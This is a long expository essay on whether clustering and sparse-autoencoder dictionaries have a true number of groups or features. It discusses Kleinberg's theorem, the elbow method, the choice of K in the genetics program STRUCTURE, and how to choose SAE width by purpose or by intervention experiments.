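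Ackerman and Ben-David instead apply the axioms to quality measures, which give each partition of the data a score. In their version of consistency, a consistent change must not worsen a partition's score, but another partition's score may improve more. For such measures, scale-invariance, richness and this form of consistency are compatible.

One of their measures, called weakest link, shows how this resolves the conflict. It takes the longest step that one needs to get around inside a group and divides it by the shortest distance between groups, so lower scores are better. For the original eight numbers and the tightened version, the scores are as follows:

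| | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 3/15 = 0.20 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Tightened numbers | 3/18.8 = 0.16 | 0.1/3 = 0.03 |

The two-group partition improved, as the new axiom requires, but the four-group partition improved more and became the best. The axioms therefore allow scores that compare partitions with different K, but they don't single out one score. Ackerman and Ben-David describe several that satisfy the axioms, and the k-means error is not among them. They recommend using such errors only to compare partitions with the same K.

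Cohen-Addad and colleagues object that the best partition under a measure of quality can change for no good reason. They keep Kleinberg's version of consistency but apply it only when the natural number of groups stays the same. They find this number with a precise form of the elbow method, choosing the K that maximizes W(K − 1)/W(K) and excluding the cases where all objects form one group or each object forms its own.

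For the original eight numbers, this ratio is 24.5 at K = 2 and 9 at K = 4, so the natural number of clusters is two. For the tightened numbers, the ratio is 51 at K = 2 and about 480 at K = 4, so the natural number becomes four. Because the natural number has changed, the modified axiom permits a new partition.

Single linkage satisfies the modified axioms on all data if its own cost function replaces W. K-means satisfies them on data with clear groups of similar size. The theorem requires each object to be more than 5.3 times as far from any other centre as from its own, and the largest group to have at most 1.5 times as many members as the smallest. Kłopotek objects that one usually can't tell in advance whether the natural number of clusters will change. The modified axiom also uses the elbow method to define that number, so it can't be evidence that the elbow method finds the true number.

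The conflict also goes away if the function returns a hierarchy. Kuroda and colleagues require that, for any partition, some distances produce a hierarchy containing its groups, and that the groups remain in the hierarchy when distances within them shrink or distances between them grow. New subgroups can then appear without displacing the old groups. Infinitely many methods satisfy these axioms, including single linkage but not complete or average linkage. Carlsson and Mémoli had narrowed the choice to one method by also requiring particular heights for the mergers.

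All of Kuroda and colleagues' methods agree on groups that are separated widely enough. Separation is measured by the largest distance within a group divided by the smallest distance from the group to an outside object. How small this ratio must be depends on the method. In the eight numbers, the ratio is 1/3 for each of the four pairs and 5/15, or 1/3, for each of the two groups of four. The two levels are equally separated by this measure, so a method with the same limit for groups of every size would include both levels or neither.

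The limit also has to allow for noise. If four objects are all exactly 1 apart, no pair belongs together more than any other. But if one distance shrinks by a ten-billionth, a method with the limit set at 1 groups that pair. A stricter limit avoids this, and the analyst has to choose it.

### What the theorem limits

Ackerman and Ben-David argue that the theorem does not show that clustering is impossible to define, although they report that people often read it that way. They trace the contradiction largely to asking for a function that returns one partition. The theorem also does not show that no true K exists, because it concerns what a rule can do across all possible distances, not how particular data arose. If two Gaussian clouds produced the data, the number of clouds is two, and the theorem still holds.

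The theorem limits any rule that chooses between nested levels from distances alone. Such a rule must either depend on the units or sometimes abandon a partition when distances within its groups shrink and distances between them grow. Outside information can settle the level of detail, whether it is a known K, a meaningful distance or an assumption about the shape of the groups, but the answer is then only as good as that information.

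The theorem mainly supports the first reason there might be no true number of clusters, which is that no number is defined until somebody says what a cluster is. It also bears on the case where the data have several real levels of clustering, because its proof relies on nested partitions. It is not evidence that the data are too few to reveal K or that they vary continuously, because the proof involves neither sampling nor continuity.

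### Do the axioms apply to dictionaries?

Kleinberg's theorem doesn't apply directly to an SAE, because an SAE doesn't return a partition and so isn't a clustering function. Fixing the SAE's width m before training also corresponds to fixing K, which is the simplest way to avoid the impossibility result. An SAE may use fewer than m latents if some never become active, but it can't add any.

The natural counterpart of scale-invariance is that multiplying all activation vectors by the same number should leave the latents' directions unchanged. For richness, one can ask whether every suitable dictionary can result from some data set. Consistency is harder to translate because it depends on whether two points are in the same group. Two tokens may share ten of their forty active latents and differ in the others, so they are neither in the same group nor in different ones.

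One possible translation is that moving every activation vector part of the way towards its reconstruction should not change the dictionary. The best dictionary with a fixed width and a fixed number of active latents satisfies this. Here the error is the distance between the data and their reconstruction, which is the square root of the summed squared errors. Suppose it is 10 for the best dictionary and at least 10 for every other. If each vector moves halfway to its reconstruction by the best dictionary, the data as a whole move by 5, and that dictionary's error falls to 5. The error of any other dictionary can fall by at most the distance the data moved, so it is still at least 5.

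This dictionary also meets the condition on scale, because multiplying the data and the activations by the same number leaves the best directions unchanged. These versions of the axioms therefore don't produce Kleinberg's contradiction at a fixed width. A rule that also chose m might violate them. For example, if researchers always took the narrowest dictionary with an error below 10% of the variance, moving the data towards their reconstructions could allow an even narrower dictionary to meet that limit. Kleinberg's proof doesn't establish whether every rule for choosing m must fail in some such way.

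Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of real text, some of which had no datasets in common. Between 26% and 59% of the SAE directions had a match in the SAE trained on another collection. For directions found by principal component analysis, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero. So part of a fixed-width dictionary can survive a large change in the data, but this test doesn't show whether the width was right.

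The theorem does apply directly to methods that divide activation vectors into separate regions, such as the dictionary described earlier, which grows until no new regions appear. The dictionary's resolution setting plays the same role as r in single linkage.

### The sparsity penalty as a length scale

The penalty weight λ in an ordinary SAE is also a setting like r, although it doesn't look like a distance. Suppose that all latent directions have length 1, and multiply every activation vector x by α. If the activations z grow by the same factor, the loss for one vector becomes

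‖αx − W_dec(αz)‖² + λ Σⱼ αzⱼ = α² [‖x − W_dec z‖² + (λ/α) Σⱼ zⱼ]

The factor α² in front is the same for every dictionary, so it doesn't affect which one is best. Training on the enlarged vectors with penalty λ therefore gives the same solution as training on the original vectors with penalty λ/α, apart from the size of the activations. Doubling the length of the vectors effectively halves the penalty. A bias vector doesn't change the argument, because it can grow by the same factor.

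The argument also holds with a standard encoder that sets negative values to zero, since multiplying its input and its biases by α multiplies its output by α. Some SAEs allow directions of any length and multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction. Dorrell shows that this loss has the same solutions up to scaling. In practice, training on rescaled vectors can still give different results because of the learning rate and the starting weights.

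An example shows how λ affects the number of latents. Take three perpendicular activation vectors with lengths 2, 4 and 12, leave out the bias, and set λ to 6. A latent that points straight at a vector of length ℓ has the loss

(ℓ − z)² + 6z

This is smallest at z = ℓ − 3, or at z = 0 if ℓ is less than 3. The vector of length 2 therefore gets no latent, and the best dictionary uses two latents however many are available. If we double all the vectors, their lengths are 4, 8 and 24, and the best dictionary uses three latents. If we halve the original vectors, only the longest is still above 3, and the best dictionary uses one.

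Dorrell proves a general version of this. Once small adjustments can't improve the trained solution, adding latents can lower the loss only if some vector is more than λ/2 away from its reconstruction. The penalty weight λ therefore sets a distance below which differences between vectors don't justify new latents, much as r sets a distance below which objects belong together.

The same value of λ can have different effects in different models or layers. If the vectors in one layer are twice as long as those in another but otherwise similar, the same λ effectively penalises the first layer half as much. Dictionaries from the two layers may then differ in granularity even if the layers are organised in the same way.

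Researchers can avoid this by rescaling the activation vectors to a standard average length before training. In the small example, the average length is 6, so the limit of 3 is half the average, whatever the units. But this resembles the stopping rule based on the largest distance and has a similar drawback. If the longest vector grows from 12 to 30, the average rises to 12 and the limit to 6, so the vector of length 4 loses its latent even though it has not changed.

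A TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and has no sparsity penalty, doesn't have this length scale. Multiplying the vectors by α multiplies all activations by α, so the same latents stay active. Its granularity depends on m and the number of active latents, both of which the researcher chooses.

### Is there a theorem for dictionaries?

Nobody seems to have proved a counterpart of Kleinberg's theorem for dictionaries. The nearest extension concerns graphs, in which only some pairs of objects have a distance. Strazzeri and Sánchez-García (2018), in *Possibility results for graph clustering*, proved that on any connected graph with at least three objects, the axioms remain contradictory even if richness requires only that every partition into connected groups be possible. But the output is still a partition, so the result doesn't apply to SAEs.

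In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved an impossibility theorem about SAEs, though it concerns the choice of latents rather than width. Some dictionaries don't determine which latents should be active, so any continuous encoder for them has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs. For example, in a plane with directions along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the point (3, 2) can be written exactly with two latents as either 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) or 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1).

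Nelson and colleagues also show that the problem can be avoided, because the activations are nearly unique if the latents that occur together are distinct enough and some further conditions hold. They compare training runs at the same width, so neither result shows whether that width is right.

Kleinberg also co-wrote the strongest result in the opposite direction, Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem for sparse features. It doesn't conflict with the 2002 theorem, where richness requires the method to be able to return any partition, because Peng and colleagues use "richness" for an assumption about the data, that features combine and vary freely. Their assumptions specify far more about the data than a table of distances does.

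The width their theorem singles out doesn't depend on a length scale, because multiplying the vectors by α changes only the features' strengths. But no sparse dictionary of reasonable width reconstructs real activation vectors exactly, so a rule based on the theorem needs an error tolerance. Researchers can make the tolerance independent of the units by stating it as a share of the variance, but the width then depends on the share they choose.

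## Choosing a number by purpose

The numbers 0, 1, 4, 5, 20, 21, 24 and 25 form two groups or four, depending on what the analyst counts as a cluster. The purpose of the analysis can determine which number to use. A shop that can afford to print two catalogues needs two groups of customers, whatever gaps appear in its sales data. Choosing the number of clusters this way is easy to defend, but it seems to abandon the idea that a grouping can be right or wrong.

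### Aims before methods

Hennig distinguishes realist aims from constructive ones. Researchers with a realist aim look for a structure that exists whether or not anyone analyses it, such as species. Researchers with a constructive aim divide the data for a practical purpose, such as making a database quicker to search. A market researcher, for example, can work with segments that have no sharp boundaries between them.

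There is no sharp border between finding real categories and constructing convenient ones. Marx defined social classes by who owns the means of production and regarded them as a real feature of society. Others define classes by occupation, education, wealth or patterns of contact, and some see no clear borders and use classes only as a convenient way to describe inequality. Even someone who believes classes are real therefore has to decide what counts as one, and the choice of variables settles much of that. A real category may also leave no trace in the data. If men and women answer an attitude survey in the same way, no clustering of the answers will separate them.

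Hennig lists 13 properties that someone might want in clusters, including small distances within clusters, large distances between them, good representation by a centre, stability, similar sizes and a low number of clusters. These properties can conflict. For example, no partition of the eight numbers both keeps members of a group within 2 of each other and leaves gaps of at least 10 between groups. Dividing them into four pairs leaves gaps of only 3, while dividing them into the two larger groups puts numbers that differ by 5 in the same group. Similarly, a dense region can be so long that its ends are far apart, and a partition into a few large clusters is often more stable than one into many homogeneous clusters.

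The purpose of the clustering determines which property should take priority. If a database shows users one image per cluster, the other images in that cluster need to resemble it. If salespeople have to recognise market segments, a few variables should be enough to describe each one.

Choosing the number of clusters by purpose makes the result depend on the researcher. Hennig argues that clustering becomes scientific through "transparent and open communication" rather than through having a unique answer. He wants researchers to say what makes objects belong together and why, so that others can dispute it. Researchers can still learn something unexpected from the data. Some whom Hennig advised realised that small clusters were useless to them only after a method had produced some. He allows them to change their criteria at that point, but says they will normally need new data to convince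 others of the result.

von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, reach a similar position by asking whether a general procedure could rank clustering algorithms. The main obstacle, they argue, is that nobody can evaluate an algorithm well without knowing why the user wants clusters and what the user will do with them. They conclude that researchers should always study clustering together with its end use. If the clusters serve to predict sales, for instance, one can compare values of K by the accuracy of the predictions. The best K is then a fact about the data and the task together, and another task may have a different one.

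### Species as a test case

A realist can object that some groupings exist whether or not anyone chooses them. Every atom has a whole number of protons, so no element lies between carbon, with six, and nitrogen, with seven. Chemists can group the elements however they like without changing how many there are.

The number of species is harder to treat as a choice made for a purpose. If two kinds of frog share a pond and never produce offspring together, they stay separate whether or not a biologist has a use for the distinction. Interbreeding spreads genes within each kind but not between them, so members of a kind also resemble one another in many traits that nobody used to define the group. Market segments usually have no similar process that keeps them separate and makes their members alike.

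Hennig agrees that some distinctions seem impossible to escape, and connects this with the philosopher Hasok Chang's idea of reality as whatever is not subject to our will. But he denies that such distinctions give any one classification special authority. Biologists, for example, still disagree about what a species is. If a species is defined by the ability to interbreed, groups on two islands may belong to the same species even if they never meet. That definition doesn't directly apply to bacteria, which reproduce by dividing.

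Once biologists agree on a criterion, the realist is right that the number of frog species in the pond is a discovery, and an observed mating could prove a count wrong. The choice of criterion isn't arbitrary either if one criterion explains much more than its rivals. But a table of measurements contains neither the criterion nor the explanation, so a researcher needs evidence of a process that keeps the groups apart to defend a realist claim about K. Population geneticists often have such evidence and have still had trouble with K.

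### How many ancestral populations?

*Inference of Population Structure Using Multilocus Genotype Data* (Pritchard, Stephens and Donnelly, 2000) introduced STRUCTURE, a program that sorts individuals into K populations by their DNA. An individual has two copies of each place in the genome that the program examines (a locus), and the copies can be different versions, called alleles. The program assumes that each population has its own allele frequencies. It also assumes that, within a population, the two copies are independent of each other and of those at other loci, as one would expect if mating is random.

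Suppose an allele has a frequency of 0.9 in one population and 0.1 in another, and a researcher unknowingly samples equal numbers from both. The allele's frequency in the whole sample is 0.5, so if the sample came from a single randomly mating population, 0.5² or 25% of individuals would have two copies. In the mixed sample, the share is (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 41%. The program STRUCTURE looks for groups within which such surpluses disappear. Like k-means, it alternates between estimating the allele frequencies from the current groups and reassigning individuals. It draws the new values at random according to their probability, so a long run gives a range of plausible solutions.

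The program also allows for mixed ancestry. If a share qₖ of an individual's genome comes from population k, where the allele has frequency pₖ, the expected frequency for that individual is

Σₖ qₖ pₖ

K in STRUCTURE is more like the width of a dictionary than K in k-means is, because an SAE's decoder also adds up contributions from shared units. However, an SAE's activations need not sum to 1, as STRUCTURE's ancestry shares do.

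To compare values of K, one would like to know the probability of the data X under each. Pritchard and colleagues could not compute this reliably, so they used an approximation:

ln Pr(X | K) ≈ −μ/2 − σ²/8

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of −2 ln(likelihood) over the sampled solutions. The paper describes the assumptions behind the formula as "dubious at best" and offers it as an "ad hoc guide".

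It worked well on the Taita thrush, an endangered bird that lives in fragments of cloud forest in Kenya. The sample had 155 birds from four fragments, with data from seven loci. The last column is calculated on the assumption that all five values of K were equally likely beforehand.

| K | ln Pr(X given K) | Probability of K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,144 | about 0 |
| 2 | −2,769 | about 0 |
| 3 | −2,678 | 0.993 |
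| 4 | −2,683 | 0.007 |
| 5 | −2,688 | 0.00005 |

The three clusters matched three of the fragments for all but a few birds. The four birds from the smallest fragment fell in the same cluster as those from a nearby fragment. Pritchard and colleagues got these results before they knew where the birds had been caught, and separate tracking of ringed and radio-tagged birds showed that few moved between fragments. The known barrier and the independent evidence make it hard to dismiss the number three as a convenience.

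Other cases were less clear. In one simulation, two populations had merged two generations before sampling. STRUCTURE gave K = 2, but five groups would also have made sense, one for each possible number of grandparents from the first population, from zero to four. Pritchard and colleagues also described a species spread over a continuous plain, whose allele frequencies change gradually with distance. Someone who samples it at six places might find six clusters, but that number would only reflect the sampling plan.

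### A rule that often gives two

Evanno, Regnaut and Goudet (2005), in *Detecting the number of clusters of individuals using the software STRUCTURE*, tested the program on simulated populations with different patterns of migration. In most cases the estimated probability of the data did not identify the correct K. They proposed looking for the sharpest bend in the curve instead. Writing L(K) for ln Pr(X | K), their statistic is

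ΔK = mean of |L(K + 1) − 2L(K) + L(K − 1)| / s[L(K)]

where s is the standard deviation over repeated runs. The rule picks the K with the highest ΔK. It can never pick one population, because that would require a value for L(0).

For the thrushes, the numerator is 284 at K = 2, 96 at K = 3 and 0 at K = 4. The rule would therefore give two populations unless L varied about three times as much between runs at K = 2 as at K = 3. The first split often improves the fit most, so the sharpest bend tends to come right after it, even when further splits are just as real.

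This seems to have affected many published results. *The K=2 conundrum* (2017) reviewed 1,264 studies that used STRUCTURE. According to the summary of the review's data, 822 of them used ΔK, and 443 of these (54%) reported two populations, a larger share than in the other studies. In simulations, ΔK often gave two even when there were more subpopulations. The developers of both methods had recommended repeating the analysis within each group, but very few studies did.

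Choosing a small K for simplicity can also produce the wrong groups. *The computer program STRUCTURE does not reliably identify the main genetic clusters* tested the program on simulated populations that had split in a simple hierarchy. With too few clusters, the program often formed groups that did not fit this history, so a coarse result is not always a correct summary of a finer one.

### One plot, three histories

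Lawson, van Dorp and Falush (2018), in *A tutorial on how not to over-interpret STRUCTURE and ADMIXTURE bar plots*, write that for real data the assumption of a true K "is always incorrect". Their reasons include that the sample may contain close relatives, variation may be continuous over distance, populations may be nested, and groups may have split and merged at different times. They consider it more useful to ask whether the model is a good enough approximation.

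Even a suitable K can be misleading. Lawson and colleagues simulated three histories for the same population. In one, the population was a recent mixture of three others, in the proportions 50%, 35% and 15%. In another, half its ancestry came from a population missing from the sample. In the third, it had not mixed, but a closely related population had recently shrunk to small numbers. ADMIXTURE, a faster program based on a similar model, gave nearly identical plots for all three.

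The researchers could tell the histories apart by checking which individuals were most closely related along each stretch of the genome. After recent mixing, two members of the mixed population have the same source at a given place in the genome with a probability of 0.5² + 0.35² + 0.15², or about 40%, while one of them shares its source with a member of the main source population 50% of the time. Members of a recently mixed population can therefore be less closely related to each other than to members of that source population. In the other two histories, they are more closely related to each other.

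Two teams tentatively concluded from such plots that the Ari blacksmiths of Ethiopia descended from an older population, and that Ari cultivators had a more mixed origin. Further tests by a third team showed that the two groups had a common origin. They looked different because the blacksmith population had been small for a time, probably as a result of the blacksmiths' marginal position in society.

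The choice of sample also matters, because it can lead to a false conclusion that persists across many values of K. One study included many people from Melanesia and East Asia, but the French were its only Europeans. For every K from 2 to 9, the French appeared to be a mixture of East Asians and Melanesians. They got their own cluster only at K = 10.

### What geneticists do now

STRUCTURE's developers have repeatedly warned against taking K literally. *Population Genomics and the Statistical Values of Race* quotes them as saying that estimates of K work well when there are a few discrete populations, but that real data may have no natural answer. In *Population structure*, a chapter of a human genetics textbook, Pritchard (2024) writes that K usually has no single true value. He prefers values that help people understand the data, and notes that many papers show results for several values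 of K.

One of his examples is a study of northeast Africa, where plots with two different values of K show different parts of the same history. With K = 4, the main components are West African ancestry, Nilotic ancestry, and a combined European and Middle Eastern ancestry. With K = 10, European and Middle Eastern ancestry split into separate components, and further components appear, including one most common in two Ethiopian groups.

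Researchers have adopted this approach to different degrees. *Integration of Morphological and Genome-Wide SNP Data Reveals Regional Diversity*, a study of Thai swamp buffalo, treats K = 3, 6 and 7 as alternative resolutions. *Ecological and Mutation‐Order Speciation in Senecio*, on a genus of flowering plants, still computes ΔK along with the original guide, but the researchers then chose the smallest K that showed the main structure because they wanted to know whether populations group by geography or by ecology.

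Lawson and colleagues warn that showing several values of K makes it easier for users to find support for their preconceptions in the results. They recommend following up with other methods that test specific hypotheses. The realist question then changes from how many populations there are to one that other evidence can help answer, such as whether two groups have mixed.

### Stating the aim of a dictionary

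Leask and colleagues similarly suggest training SAEs of several widths and choosing the one that suits the task, such as detecting a concept (probing), removing knowledge from a model (unlearning) or changing its behaviour (steering). But they admit that their methods do not show which width to use for a given task.

Researchers can partly make up for the lack of a rule for choosing a width by deciding how to measure success before they compare widths. Suppose a company wants to detect requests about explosives. It could count missed requests and false alarms, and limit the number of latents it monitors. It would then compare the widths on one set of labelled texts and test the best one on another, because the best of eight widths on one sample will usually look better than it is. This aim is constructive, so success is not evidence about the true number of features.

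The same company might need a different width to remove the knowledge, since benchmark comparisons suggest that wide dictionaries can make a broad concept harder to isolate. Reporting one "best" width for both tasks would hide the fact that they may need different widths.

A claim such as "this model has a separate feature for each day of the week" has a realist aim, so convenience can't justify it. Stating that aim requires saying what would count as a separate feature. One could require, for example, that altering the Monday feature changes the model's predictions about Monday but not about other days. This criterion would define separate features much as the ability to interbreed is used to define species, and an experiment could then refute the claim.

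### Does the conclusion survive another width?

Latents in different dictionaries do not correspond one to one. A conclusion that should hold at several widths therefore has to be about something testable with every dictionary, rather than about an individual latent. For example, it could be about which texts contain a concept or how removing that concept changes the model's predictions.

No count of latents for base64 strings describes the network, because the number grew each time Bricken and colleagues widened the dictionary. They also found that the model distinguishes base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The narrowest dictionary has no latent for this distinction, but that does not refute the finding, because a narrow dictionary can miss a distinction that the network makes.

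Claims that a model lacks a representation need particular care. Peng and colleagues' latent for words starting with "a" became narrower in a middle-sized dictionary and broad again in a larger one. Anyone who had trained only the middle-sized dictionary might have concluded that the model had no general representation of these words.

The example of the French also shows that agreement across widths is not enough. Leask and colleagues' eight dictionaries had the same training text and penalty weight. If L0 was too low in all of them, compound latents could appear at many widths without being features of the network. A stronger check would also vary L0, the training text, the random seed and the type of SAE.

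Lawson and colleagues' warning about preconceptions applies more strongly to dictionaries. Someone looking for a deception latent in eight dictionaries, some with tens of thousands of latents, is likely to find one that seems to fit. Researchers should therefore report every width they tried, including those where the result did not appear. A result found at only two of eight widths may still be correct, but researchers need to explain why it did not appear at the other six.

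### Can intervention single out the units?

Choosing the width only by purpose faces a serious objection. A network's later layers compute with the activation vector that the SAE describes, and what they use from it is a fact about the network, just as which frogs mate with each other is a fact about frogs. Researchers can test what the layers use by changing part of the vector. A table of distances allows no such test, so the failure to find a true number of clusters may have little bearing on networks.

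The coloured shapes show how this could work. A blue square has the activation vector b + s, where b and s are perpendicular directions of length 1 for "blue" and "square". Six latents and nine reconstruct it equally well, so we can't use reconstruction error to choose between them. Suppose a later neuron computes s · x, where x is the activation vector. Its output is 1 for every square, and stays at 1 if we remove b. The neuron uses "square" separately from "blue", which we couldn't see from a single latent for blue squares.

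Experiments on real networks have produced similar evidence. Leask and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues on a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network represented the state of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed accordingly. Chanin and colleagues' experiment with the latent for "short" went further and traced an effect to the S component of the latent's direction.

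But in both experiments the researchers already knew which units to look for, the 64 squares of an Othello board and the letters of the alphabet. Interventions confirmed that the networks used these units. Nobody has a comparable list of everything a language model represents, and testing a proposed unit does not produce one.

Causal tests have not yet identified a best width. The simplest test is to run the model on an SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activation vector. In Leask and colleagues' series, the model's predictions improved with every doubling of the width. But this test can't identify the right units, because a dictionary that simply copied the neurons would score 100%. Interventions on single latents are more informative, but no experiment seems to have found a width at which the latents begin to match the units the network uses.

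### When interventions succeed at several levels

One reply to the objection is that interventions can work at more than one level. Suppose the network with the coloured shapes has another later neuron, which computes b · x + s · x − 1 and sets negative values to zero. Among the nine kinds of object, it is active only for blue squares. The table shows what both neurons do when someone alters the vector of a blue square:

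| Change to the vector | Neuron for squares | Neuron for blue squares |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove b | 1 | 0 |
| Remove s | 0 | 0 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |

For the neuron that detects squares, removing the blue direction b does nothing, removing the square direction s lowers the output by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1, so the effects add up. For the neuron that detects blue squares, removing either direction lowers the output by 1, and removing both lowers it by 1 rather than 2, so the output depends on the combination. Someone studying only the first neuron would have causal evidence for counting colours and shapes as the units, while someone studying only the second would have causal evidence for counting combinations.

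This reply shows that successful interventions need not single out one level, but there could still be a definite number of units. The right width could be the total over all levels, as with a hierarchy of features. The levels in this example also belong to different layers. The vector contains only colours and shapes, and the network combines them in the next step. A defender of true features could reasonably say that six is the right number for the first layer.

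The objection faces a harder problem in real networks, where removing almost any direction will change many outputs slightly. Researchers have to decide how large an effect must be before it counts, and they would find many separate units with a low limit and few with a high one. The limit resembles the distance r at which single linkage stops joining objects, but it has one advantage: a change in the probability of the next word means the same thing whatever the scale of the activation vectors. Researchers can therefore choose the limit for a reason and then discover how many units pass it.

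Intervention can also show that there are no separate units to count. When Bhalla and colleagues moved a model's internal representation from Wednesday to Thursday, its predictions changed smoothly. This supports treating the days as positions along a curve, at least in that layer, however many latents an SAE uses to cover the curve.

To test the objection directly, researchers could fix the smallest effect that counts, then train dictionaries of increasing width at several values of L0. In each dictionary, they would count the latents whose effect no combination of the others reproduces. If this count levelled off as the width grew, that would be evidence for a definite set of units at the chosen minimum effect. If it kept rising, researchers would not have found a definite number even by intervening on the latents.
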